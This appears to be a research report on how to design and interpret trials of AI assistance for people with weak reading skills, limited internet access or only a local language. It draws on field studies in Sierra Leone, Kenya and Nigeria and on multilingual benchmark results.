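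In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how the fluency of a request affects the quality of the reply. They had a language model translate Chinese requests for help with writing tasks into English at different levels of fluency, then compared the replies of 34 open-weight models. Moving up one step on a four-step scale for a single feature, such as vocabulary or spelling and punctuation, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Moving from the bottom step to the top on one feature would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.2.

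The models didn't copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but replies to requests with poorer vocabulary and organisation tended to have the same weaknesses. This hurts someone who needs a polished job application. Simpler vocabulary could help a weak reader who wants an explanation, but it would lower the quality score.

Part of the effect may come from missing information rather than unfair treatment by the model, because a low score for content meant that the request was vague or incomplete. An AI judge scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human readers. Still, Zhou and colleagues identify a problem that weak writers could meet in any typed conversation, even when the model knows nothing about their education. They looked only at the first reply. Follow-up questions might repair some of the damage, but users would have to read and type more.

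### Which conditions help weak readers

A good answer doesn't help someone who can't read it. A systematic review, *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, found that chatbots' health advice was easier to understand than web pages but suited people with at least a high school education. Asking for simpler language may not be enough. *Classroom AI* (2026) found that models told to answer for third graders, who are about eight or nine, still wrote above that level. Training the models further on examples written for each school grade worked better than instructions alone. Researchers often judge such texts with formulas based on word and sentence length, which don't measure whether a particular person understood the advice.

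Taken together, the trials suggest that uplift for weaker readers will be larger when:

- the assistant already has the facts of the case, or asks for them one at a time;
- it produces something the person can use as it stands, such as a completed letter;
- its answers are short and plain, or spoken;
- the person gets some training or a simple guide to follow.

Uplift will probably be smaller, and may be negative, when people have to describe a complicated problem in writing, choose among several suggestions or spot mistakes in a long answer. These predictions come from studies of people who could read, and most rest on comparisons between different trials.

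The features that raise uplift can also make errors harder to notice. Someone who can't read a finished letter can still send it, but can't tell if it names the wrong benefit or date. A study with weak readers should therefore count the wrong answers people acted on as well as the tasks they completed.

Researchers should also measure reading directly. They can ask participants to read a short everyday text in a language they know and explain what it means, then report uplift by reading level as well as by schooling. They need to read the consent form and instructions aloud to everyone, including the control group. Whoever reads them aloud should not explain the task, because the control group would then be getting help from a human adviser.

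To measure how much weak reading limits uplift, a trial could give one group an assistant's written answers, read the same answers aloud to another group, and give a control group no AI. Suppose 10% of weak readers succeed without AI, 20% with written answers and 45% with spoken ones (invented numbers). The uplift is 10 points with written answers and 35 with spoken ones, so having to read the answers reduces these users' uplift by 25 points.

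No trial described here tested users with little schooling or weak reading, and none set out to recruit people who cannot read. The Argentine, German and Texan participants were all at least at the end of secondary school or in advanced vocational training. The Kenyan owners typed their questions and read the replies on WhatsApp, and Bean and colleagues used written scenarios. These trials therefore provide no direct estimate of uplift for people who cannot read, and on tasks where a wrong answer does harm, it is uncertain whether the uplift would be positive or negative.

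## Testing users who had no internet or expert help before

People can lack access to the internet or experts in at least four ways, but few of them have nothing at all to turn to. A control group that gets nothing may therefore be the wrong comparison for people who had neither before AI arrived.

| What is missing | What people can still do | Control condition that matches |
|---|---|---|
| A signal | Ask people nearby, use books | No internet and no AI |
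| Money for data or a phone | Go online briefly, borrow a phone | The small amount of data they normally buy |
| The habit of searching | Message people, occasionally search | Their usual tools, with no push to search |
| An expert they can reach | Look things up, ask a colleague, guess | Their usual tools and colleagues |

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network (ITU, 2026). Yet 2 billion people are offline, and at most about one in eight of them lives outside 3G coverage. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

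Many of the others can't afford internet access. In the median country, a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income. In the least developed countries, the median is 6.1%, about three times the level that ITU treats as affordable. Phones are an even bigger obstacle. According to figures from GSMA, the mobile industry's association, the cheapest internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income on average, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa (Pham, *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could widen global AI divide*).

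GSMA also counts 3.1 billion people who are offline despite living within mobile coverage, which seems to contradict ITU's total of 2 billion people offline. GSMA's number is probably higher mainly because it counts people as online only if they use mobile internet on their own device. Somebody who borrows a relative's phone can be online in ITU's figures and offline in GSMA's. Researchers who recruit "people without internet access" therefore have to state whether they accept people who borrow phones, because those people may already have used a chatbot.

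### Teachers who had a connection but seldom searched

The most detailed evidence on people who have internet access but rarely search the web comes from Sierra Leone. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and head teachers sent to a chatbot over 17 months. Teachers messaged the chatbot as a WhatsApp contact. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and was instructed to use short, simple English and to take into account that classrooms had few resources. Teachers received one to several hours of training.

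These teachers were used to technology. In a survey of one group, 91% used WhatsApp every day, but only 3% searched the web daily for help with teaching, and 25% did so at least monthly. By comparison, 53% used the chatbot on at least one day in 30, on average.

To find out why, the researchers entered a sample of the teachers' questions into the local version of Google, using settings that imitated a cheap phone in Freetown, and compared the results with the chatbot's replies.

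| Average for | One search result | One AI reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3,311 words | 156 words |
| Data needed to load it | 2,499 KB | 0.80 KB |
| Cost per thousand | $2.41 | $0.30 in 2024 |

A search result used about 3,107 times as much data as an AI reply, and the reply cost 87% less. This advantage is recent, since a thousand AI replies would have cost $30.70 in early 2022. Almost all of the $0.30 is for computing, which the operator of a free chatbot pays. The teacher pays only for data, and at the price the researchers used, receiving a thousand replies costs less than a tenth of a cent. (That counts only the text of the reply and leaves out anything WhatsApp adds. The search figure likewise leaves out the page that lists the results.)

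The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers without knowing the source of each one. On a five-point scale, AI answers scored 1.23 points higher than search results for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. The teachers thought 10% of the AI answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results.

These ratings probably make the chatbot look better than it is compared with search, because raters who were shown search results saw only one each, picked at random from the top five. For one question about the word "effect", the result was a page about "affect". Someone searching would have skipped that page and opened another, although on a slow phone this takes more time and data.

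Most of what the chatbot told the teachers was already on the web. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top five search results contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's reply, according to a language model that compared the texts. In 69% of the conversations, the teachers asked for facts or explanations of concepts, which search engines should handle well. The teachers could have found much of this information online before, but they seldom looked.

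A trial that gave its control group a good search connection would therefore understate how much the chatbot improves on what these teachers normally do. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a teacher has ten questions a month. Without the chatbot, the teacher searches for the answer to one of them and has a 70% chance of finding it. With the chatbot, the teacher asks about five and has an 80% chance of getting each answer. The number of questions answered rises on average from 0.7 to 4 a month, a gain of 3.3. If a trial instead gave both groups free data and had them look up all ten questions, the search group would answer 7 on average and the chatbot group 8, a gain of 1.

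Using a control group with no sources would err in the other direction, because 68.5% of teachers in the survey consulted books for information about teaching and 37% consulted the internet. The best comparison would be similar teachers who carried on as usual, but Björkegren and colleagues had no such group. They also asked about search only after the teachers had the chatbot, and five people said they had stopped searching because of it, so search may have been slightly more common before.

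The study has other limits. English was a main language at home for 95% of the surveyed teachers, and chatbots work best in English. The model is old, and a newer one correctly answered the questions that the researchers had confirmed the old one got wrong. Most importantly, the researchers measured how people used and rated answers, not whether lessons improved or pupils learned more. The study therefore shows that AI made information easier to reach, but it does not estimate uplift in teaching.

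### When AI arrives with lessons, teachers and computers

A trial in Edo State, Nigeria, did measure learning. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank programme in which first-year senior secondary students practised English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. They found that the programme raised test scores by 0.31 standard deviations, several times the effect of Khanmigo in Tennessee.

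Besides using a chatbot, the students attended sessions twice a week and had guidance from teachers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This gave them extra English practice, adult attention and time on a computer, any of which could have raised their scores without AI. The Decoder also reports gains in digital skills, which students might pick up from using almost any software.

As in Tennessee, the result is the combined effect of the whole program. To find out how much Copilot added, researchers would have to give the control group the same after-school hours, teachers and computers, with ordinary exercises in place of the chatbot.

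The Decoder describes the chatbot programme's gain of 0.3 standard deviations as nearly two years of additional learning. This conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year, and it implies that students in these schools gain roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. In a school where students normally gain 0.3 a year, the same improvement would amount to one year of additional learning.

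The same problem arises when researchers give phones or data to people who had neither. A person with a new phone can call a relative, check a price or watch a video, so the difference from a group with no phone includes all of that. A trial could use three groups:

- one that carries on as before;
- one that gets a phone and data, with AI blocked;
- one that gets the same phone and data, with AI.

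Comparing people given a phone and internet connection with people given the same things plus AI measures the uplift from AI among people who have a connection. Comparing the group given AI with people who carry on as before measures the effect of the whole package. The group given only a phone and connection also shows what an internet subsidy could achieve on its own. If the AI works by voice call on phones that people already own, researchers can leave out the new phones, so the effect of the phones doesn't get mixed with the effect of the AI.

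### Clinics with few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi.

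The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes and suggest diagnoses and treatments. Both groups used the same electronic record system, and the tool ran automatically inside it. The trial therefore separates the effect of the AI from the effects of new software, devices and staff much better than the Edo programme does. Some advice may still have spread between officers in the same clinic, and a configuration error briefly gave a few control officers access to the tool.

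Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that AI prevented about five failures per thousand patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than the other. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

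About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which is close to a ceiling effect. Penda already audits its clinics and gives officers regular feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. That is plausible, but a clinic with paper records would need computers before it could use this tool, and the trial would then again measure the combined effect of the computers and the tool.

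Officers often didn't fully follow the tool's advice, even when it was good. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool issued its most serious kind of warning. The panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Since so little of the advice was bad, the officers' usual mistake must have been not fully following good advice.

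An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Those results required an active campaign to get clinicians to use the tool, whereas Penda added no incentives or enforcement in the later trial. A health ministry that expects the larger benefit may have to pay for the campaign as well as the software.

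The two studies also measured different things. Even in the later trial, the odds that reviewers of the records judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the researchers found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever.

AI assistance may improve health workers' notes more than it improves patients' care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria feedback from a language model. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

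Laboratory results were mixed too. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The health workers did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested.

One possible explanation is that a model can make a plan fit the notes better without making the notes more accurate. If the health worker has missed a symptom, neither the model nor an academic reading the notes later can take it into account. Ratings of written answers, like those in Sierra Leone, may overstate uplift for the same reason. Researchers who bring doctors into a clinic to measure outcomes should keep them from advising the health workers until the measurements are complete. Otherwise the control group gains expert help it normally lacks.

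### Telephone lines for people who do not read

Farmers often have no expert to ask. India has fewer than one agricultural adviser for every 750 farmers, and Kenya has fewer than one for every 1,000. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, built under the AIEP initiative with Gates Foundation funding. Most combine an app or WhatsApp for smartphones with a telephone line for basic phones.

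A farmer who can't read might call to ask when to plant beans. Software turns the question into text and translates it into English. It then fetches a weather forecast, and a language model finds planting advice and writes a reply. Other software translates the reply back and reads it aloud, 5 to 8 seconds after the question. A mistake at any stage can spoil the answer, and the farmer hears only the final result.

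A survey of more than 800 farmers found high satisfaction, but 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. Among those who had not used the advice, half blamed a lack of money or supplies. Voice helped these farmers reach information, but some still couldn't understand it and others lacked the means to act on it.

The farmers in the survey were also better educated than most smallholders, with 30% reporting a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification. Collis and colleagues say partners are preparing trials of the service's effect on harvests and livelihoods. Until those trials are done, satisfaction is weak evidence of uplift, because farmers can like a service that doesn't improve their harvests.

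Those trials will need to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the telephone line. Companies ran voice services with recorded messages long before generative AI. GSMA's *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (2025) describes a pilot in Zambia by Viamo, which runs such services, in which callers could ask their own questions. If a trial compared this kind of line with no line, the measured benefit would include the benefit of getting any advice by phone. To learn what AI adds, researchers could give the control group a free line with recorded messages on the same topics.

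### How many people keep using it

In Sierra Leone, 70% of teachers used the chatbot in the first month after training, but by the 17th month only about 25% did. If every active teacher gained 10 points on some measure (an invented figure), the average effect of offering the chatbot would fall from 7 points to 2.5. A six-week trial like the one in Edo is too short to detect this kind of decline.

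In a month, the median teacher used the chatbot on about one day and sent about three questions. The most active tenth used it on about five days and sent at least 21 questions. Low use doesn't prove the tool is useless, since one good lesson plan may last a term. But a large gain for every teacher is hard to believe if half of them use the tool so rarely.

Even these figures leave out some of the people who used the chatbot least. Björkegren and colleagues excluded 60 of 529 users because they didn't successfully send anything after the training day. That makes sense for studying how people use the chatbot, but researchers estimating the effect of offering it should include those 60, which lowers the share who used it at least once a month from 53% to about 47%. People who attended the training and never sent a question may be missing from both figures.

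More than 469 people may have used the chatbot, because some teachers shared phones. In the survey, 40% of teachers said they had lent their phones to other teachers to use it. The usage logs record phone numbers, so one number may represent several people, each of whom sent fewer questions than the logs show for that number.

In a trial that randomized individual teachers, phone sharing would also cause spillover, so randomizing whole schools would be safer. Researchers should ask each person who else used the phone, and include those users when counting how many people the programme reached.

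Chatbot use may also differ by education. Teachers with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot 130% more than those without one, though few teachers had one and the difference was not statistically significant. During pilots, some teachers struggled to write questions that the chatbot could answer well, and training helped. People who had little help before AI may therefore need more support than others to start using it.

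### The best available human

In 2023, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, proposed the "best available human" standard for deciding when AI is good enough to use. AI meets the standard if it would do better than the best person who could actually help at that time and place. For example, a chatbot may be worse than a specialist in the capital but still better than anyone a village health worker can reach.

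This is a sensible way to choose a control condition because researchers must find out who is available to patients, instead of comparing AI with an ideal doctor whom those patients will never see.

The test is weaker where nobody can check the answer. Suppose a farmer's crop looks diseased. Correct advice would save the farmer $50, and wrong advice would lead to a treatment that loses $300. A neighbour is right 60% of the time and a chatbot 80% of the time (all numbers are invented).

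| The farmer's choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Follow the neighbour | −$90 |
| Follow the chatbot | −$20 |
| Do nothing | $0 |
| Follow the chatbot, with an expert who stops 80% of the wrong advice | +$28 |

The chatbot beats the best available human, but the farmer would do better to ignore both. The chatbot becomes worth using if an expert checks its advice. But if the farmer could reach an expert, that expert would be the best available human, and the chatbot would have to beat the expert instead.

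People without an expert to ask also have more trouble judging whether an AI's answers are correct. In a sample of 100 replies from the Sierra Leone chatbot, the researchers confirmed at least three errors. In one, the chatbot wrote that English has no two-letter words and then listed some, which a teacher could easily notice. In another, it wrongly wrote that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth. A teacher with no other source would have had little reason to doubt this and might have taught it to a class.

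Wrong answers are more dangerous in medicine than in general knowledge, because a wrong dose could kill someone. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a trial by PATH, a global health organisation, and Viamo. They planned for 100 community health workers in two states to call a free AI line from basic phones, over about 3,000 patient visits. Medical experts would read the transcripts the same day, and if they found dangerous advice, one of them would call the health worker with a correction.

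This precaution protects patients, but it also gives the health workers some of the expert help they had lacked. The trial can show how well the line works with doctors supporting it. To estimate what would happen without the doctors, researchers would need to record every correction, when it arrived, and what the health worker had already done.

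## Testing users who work only in a local language

A telephone line can reach a farmer who has no smartphone, but it is useful only if the AI works well in the farmer's language. A *local-language user* is someone who can work only in a language with little online text and weaker AI support. Language affects both results that an uplift study compares, because these users find less when they search and the AI may also answer them less well.

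Suppose a study measures how many people can work out how to register a small business (invented numbers):

| Language | Success with search | Success with a chatbot | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Language A | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| Language B | 35% | 40% | 5 |

Language A has few websites, so search does much worse than in English. The chatbot learned the rules from English text and can still explain them fairly well, so uplift doubles. Language B has more useful websites, but the chatbot often misunderstands it, and most of the uplift disappears. In general:

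uplift in the local language = uplift in English + points search loses − points AI loses

This gives an uplift of 40 points for language A (20 + 30 − 10) and 5 points for language B (20 + 15 − 30). The losses have to be in percentage points because uplift can change even when search and AI lose the same share of their success rates. If both English rates halved, from 50% to 25% for search and from 70% to 35% for AI, uplift would fall from 20 points to 10.

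### Less to find and less to learn from

*Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that Bengali has about 285 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content, while English accounts for about half. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the 53 African-language editions of Wikipedia together hold less than 5% of its articles. African languages also make up under 0.5% of FineWeb2, a huge collection of non-English web text for training AI.

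People who search in a language with little written text find less information. This scarcity limits AI models less, because a model can learn something from English text and then explain it in Bengali, which researchers call *cross-lingual transfer*. Where transfer works well, an English-only study will probably underestimate how much local-language users gain from AI compared with searching in their own language.

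### The gap to English in text

In 2025 the gap between English and many African languages was still large. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 across 14 African languages on seven kinds of task. Newer models do much better, at least on exams. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, as a percentage of each model's English score. The table compares the scores of two current models with Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

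| Language | Opus 4.1 | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.8% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

On this exam, the Yoruba gap fell from about 20% in the older scores to 1.5% for Fable 5.2. The older scores come from a different translation of the test, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, still has a 13% gap, and a free service for large numbers of people may well run on such a model. Anthropic also ran the current models at their highest effort setting, which might be too slow or expensive for a phone service.

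Models from other companies show a similar trend for reasoning, but not for facts. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of its accuracy a model keeps when it gets the same question in another language. On school mathematics, the median rose from 90% among older models to 97% among newer ones. On an exam that requires reasoning, it rose from 75% to 93%. The paper found no such progress on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, though it tested this without web search. It also warns that newer models may have seen some of the test questions during training.

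Bajpai and colleagues expect larger gaps on tasks with many steps, because small losses compound. If a model kept 97% of its English success rate at each of ten steps, it would keep only about 74% over the whole task. An agent that fills in a long form could therefore lose much more of its English performance than these exam scores suggest.

Multiple-choice exams also don't measure how well a model writes in the language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate English passages through four languages in turn and back into English. An AI judge then checked whether the meaning had survived. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed on 97% of passages for chains of widely used languages and 95.5% for a South Asian chain that included Hindi and Bengali, but 78.5% for a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa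 and Amharic. On that last chain, the next best model passed on 60%, and most of the others scored below 10%.

Each model looks worse on the chain than it would on a single translation. If all five steps were equally reliable and failed independently, a 78.5% pass rate would mean about 95% per step, compared with 99% for the South Asian chain. Skorobogat and colleagues showed that their method's scores closely track users' ratings of six models, but they checked this only in seven widely used languages, none of them African or South Asian.

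Speakers of some languages also get fewer answers for the same money. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens the same content needs across languages. With one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text into tokens, Swahili needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English and Amharic needs 7.4 times as many, so a budget that covers 1,000 answers in English would cover about 136 in Amharic. With Gemma 4's system, Amharic needs only 2.5 times as many tokens as English, so much of the extra cost comes from how these systems are designed.

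### Translated tests and local knowledge

A model can pass a translated American exam and still do badly on questions about the place where its user lives. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, measures these two abilities separately. One part consists of culturally neutral questions translated from English. Speakers of each language wrote the questions in the other part, often about local food, customs or objects. Its researchers have since run the test on 2026 models.

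In Lingala, a Central African language, the best score was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The drop is larger than it looks because the translated questions have four possible answers and the local ones have two. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 89% and 44%. But there are only about 100 questions of each kind, and the Lingala speakers may have written hard local questions.

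Models score much lower in some languages, even on the translated questions. The strongest open-weight model in the test (one that anyone can download and run) averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no model scored above 33%, barely better than guessing. Yoruba and Swahili are among the better-supported African languages, so their scores are a poor guide to scores in the others.

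Further evidence that translated tests miss local knowledge comes from Northern Europe. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compared 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on translated MMLU helped predict results on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, even after allowing for each model's size and language skill. They did not clearly help predict answers about Swedish people and events, although that test also differed in requiring written answers.

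The effect of asking questions in a local language can depend on the model. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested several models on questions about African cultures. When the questions were in text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in African languages as in English. The open-weight models did worse in the African languages, especially when they had to write their own answers. A research team should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, with questions about the task written by local people.

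### Speech

A model that scores well on text won't help a caller if the speech recognition software mishears the question. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) tested speech recognition on spontaneous African speech, which includes hesitations and background noise. The best system, Sahara-v2, had an average *word error rate* of about 24%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so the transcript of a ten-word question would contain two or three errors on average.

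A chatbot can often recover the meaning of a garbled question, so a 24% error rate doesn't mean 24% of calls fail. But a mistake in a drug name or a dose could change the answer completely. On a telephone line like those Collis and colleagues describe, translation can add errors too.

Speech recognition can improve quickly when developers have suitable recordings. *WAXAL* (2026) introduced a collection of speech in 27 African languages, and training existing systems on it cut their average error rates by up to 58%. Results from a trial of a voice service may therefore go out of date sooner than results from a trial with typed questions, so researchers should record which speech software they used as well as which chatbot.

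### Connections, mixed speech and official words

In rural Bangladesh, 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns and cities, according to figures that Roy and Roy cite. If an online chatbot raised success rates by 20 percentage points among rural internet users and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain across the rural population would be about 7 points, but a study that recruited Bengali speakers online would report a gain of 20 points.

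Roy and Roy also write that general-purpose models will explain things to Bengali speakers in English, because English dominates the training data. That looks out of date, since current models can work in Bengali. Their point about connections still holds, because a better model doesn't help someone who can't access it.

People also don't speak the way test questions are written. For *AI for eGovernance*, Amol and Wanzare (2026) spoke to 17 people in Kenya, 15 users of government websites and two support staff. One user wanted translation to cover Sheng, an urban slang that mixes Swahili with English and other languages. A test in textbook Swahili won't show whether a chatbot understands Sheng, so researchers should collect real messages or recordings before choosing a model.

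Kenya's main government website is mostly in English, with Swahili largely limited to page headers, and many of its official terms have no standard Swahili equivalent. A chatbot might explain a "nil return" (a tax return declaring no income) in fluent Swahili, but the user still has to recognise the English words on the form. According to a tax support officer, some people file these returns by mistake when they should claim an exemption. Researchers should have participants complete the real form, because a quiz in Swahili would miss such errors.

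### Field studies in local languages

Researchers have studied AI with speakers of Hindi, Swahili and Kinyarwanda, but none of the studies below reports results from a trial that randomly assigned people to use either AI or search in the local language. The studies mostly show whether people use a tool and where it fails.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, offered a chatbot to recipients in Rwanda. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* reports that voice features were unreliable, the chatbot's Kinyarwanda was inconsistent, and models know more about the capital than about villages. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, an account of the same pilot, calls language "the first barrier to meaningful access". The messages show what people asked for, but not what they would have managed without the chatbot.

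*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), a study of health questions in Rwanda, had a more encouraging result. Answers from older models such as GPT-4o scored higher than local clinicians' answers on all 11 measures. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still beat the clinicians. GiveDirectly's experience may have been different because recipients' own messages were harder to understand than the study's questions. The study compared written answers, so it doesn't show whether a clinician would do better with a model's help.

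Two Hindi-language studies involving community health workers in India can help designers, but neither estimates uplift. For *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), researchers interviewed 20 workers in Rajasthan and had each try one practice conversation with a training chatbot, with no comparison group. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared ways for a chatbot to present advice, so every group had a chatbot.

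*Kissan-Dost* (2026) comes closer to comparing AI with other tools. Farmers spent 15 days under observation, 15 days with a dashboard of readings from sensors in their fields, and 15 days with a WhatsApp chatbot that explained the readings. They had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week of that phase, but used the chatbot nearly every day. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the weather or the stage of the crop may explain part of the difference. More frequent use also doesn't prove that the farmers made better decisions.

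A larger randomized trial will use Swahili. *Bridging the AI Divide*, from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh, describes a plan to test a voice assistant that works on basic phones. The trial will randomly assign 3,750 women in Tanzania who already use Viamo's phone platform. If the control group keeps Viamo's recorded messages, the trial won't compare AI with search, though the messages may be a more realistic alternative than search for women without mobile internet.

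A trial's location doesn't show which language its participants used. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a randomized trial with Afghan women, but the women had to use English, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Most of the Sierra Leone teachers also spoke English at home. Neither study tested people who could work only in a local language.

### Translation as part of the control condition

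Someone who reads only Hindi can still use much of the English web, because free tools translate the question and the pages a search finds. For a person who reads well and has a smartphone, the true alternative to a chatbot may be English search plus translation.

Suppose translation raises success with search to 45% in both languages in the first example. If the chatbot results stay the same, uplift falls from 40 points to 15 in language A and from 5 points to −5 in language B, so people working in language B would do better with translated search than with the chatbot. A trial that limited the control group to local-language pages would overstate what the chatbot adds for people who already use translation. For people who have never tried translation, local-language search may be closer to how they normally work.

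Of the tasks Azime and colleagues reviewed, translating into African languages was notably difficult for AI models. Even a careful translation can lose a distinction that a question depends on. The *Global PIQA* team dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use the same verb for both. In such languages, translated search may be a weak alternative to the chatbot, but the chatbot could make the same mistakes.

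Chatbot users can use translation too, by asking in English and translating the reply. A trial that wants to isolate what the chatbot adds should therefore let both groups use the same translation tool. Many translation tools are themselves AI models, so researchers also need to decide in advance whether "without AI" allows them. One solution is to use three groups:

- one that searches in the local language;
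- one that searches the whole web with a translation tool;
- one that has the same search and translation, plus the chatbot.

In Kenya, people often rely on another person to translate for them. A support officer told Amol and Wanzare that over half the traffic to the tax website comes from cyber cafés, where attendants explain the rules and may mislead people. Long queues before student loan deadlines lead to rushed forms and errors that can lose applicants their funding. For these users, the realistic control is a trip to the café, including its costs and the mistakes made there. An AI tool might also help the attendant more than the customer, so a trial should record who uses it.

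Researchers should also measure participants' English, because many people know some English but aren't fluent. In Kenya, for example, English is often a third language. Someone with limited English might search in it but learn less from what they find. Roy and Roy cite an experiment with 294 university students in which those taught in a foreign language learned less than those taught in their own.

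### The gap in misuse testing

Researchers have found that AI safeguards are weaker in some less-resourced languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) and *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still found differences between English and African languages. Neither tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how far those models have closed the gap.

An English-only misuse study could understate or overstate how much AI would help someone who works only in another language. That person may find less information online without AI, and the AI's safeguards may be weaker in their language, both of which would increase uplift. But the AI may also give worse answers in that language, which would reduce uplift.

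Weaker safeguards matter less for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which ran chatbots without their usual filters. But the trial also required English, so it didn't measure how well the same models help people in other languages. A person who works in Amharic or Bengali may have years of scientific training, so a developer can't assume this group is too unskilled to cause harm.

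## Recruiting several populations and applying results to people not tested

A trial measures uplift only for the people who take part, but a school system or government agency has to decide for everyone it serves. Researchers can narrow this gap by recruiting several kinds of people and combining the groups' results to estimate the average uplift in a population with a different mix of those groups.

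### Recruiting and randomizing within groups

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the traits likely to change uplift. Candidates include reading ability, working language, earlier internet access, skill at the task and AI literacy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* expects the last two to matter most. Researchers usually have to choose two or three, because five traits with two levels each make 32 groups. In a trial of 400 people, each group would then have about six people with AI and six without.

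2. Set a target number for each group and recruit until it is full. An online advertisement won't reach people who have never been online, so recruiters may have to visit markets or clinics. Convenience can also distort misuse studies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that AI companies may test their own employees, who may have more technical skill than many attackers.

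3. Randomize within each group. If a trial includes 40 people who can't read and researchers toss a coin for each, there is about a 27% chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16. Researchers can prevent this by giving the AI to two of every four people in the group. They need to measure the traits beforehand, since using the AI could change how people rate their own skills.

4. Report success without AI (Y0) and with AI (Y1) for each group, as well as the difference. In the grant example, an agency that saw only the gains would not know that 70% of local-language users still fail with AI.

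### Why comparing groups takes so many people

A trial large enough to measure average uplift is usually too small to show that one group gains more than another. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose a trial has N people in two equal groups, and half of each group gets the AI. To estimate average uplift, researchers compare N/2 people with N/2 people. To estimate the difference in uplift between the groups, they need four averages, each from only N/4 people. If σ is the standard deviation of results within each of these four sets, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) are:

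standard error of the average uplift = 2σ/√N

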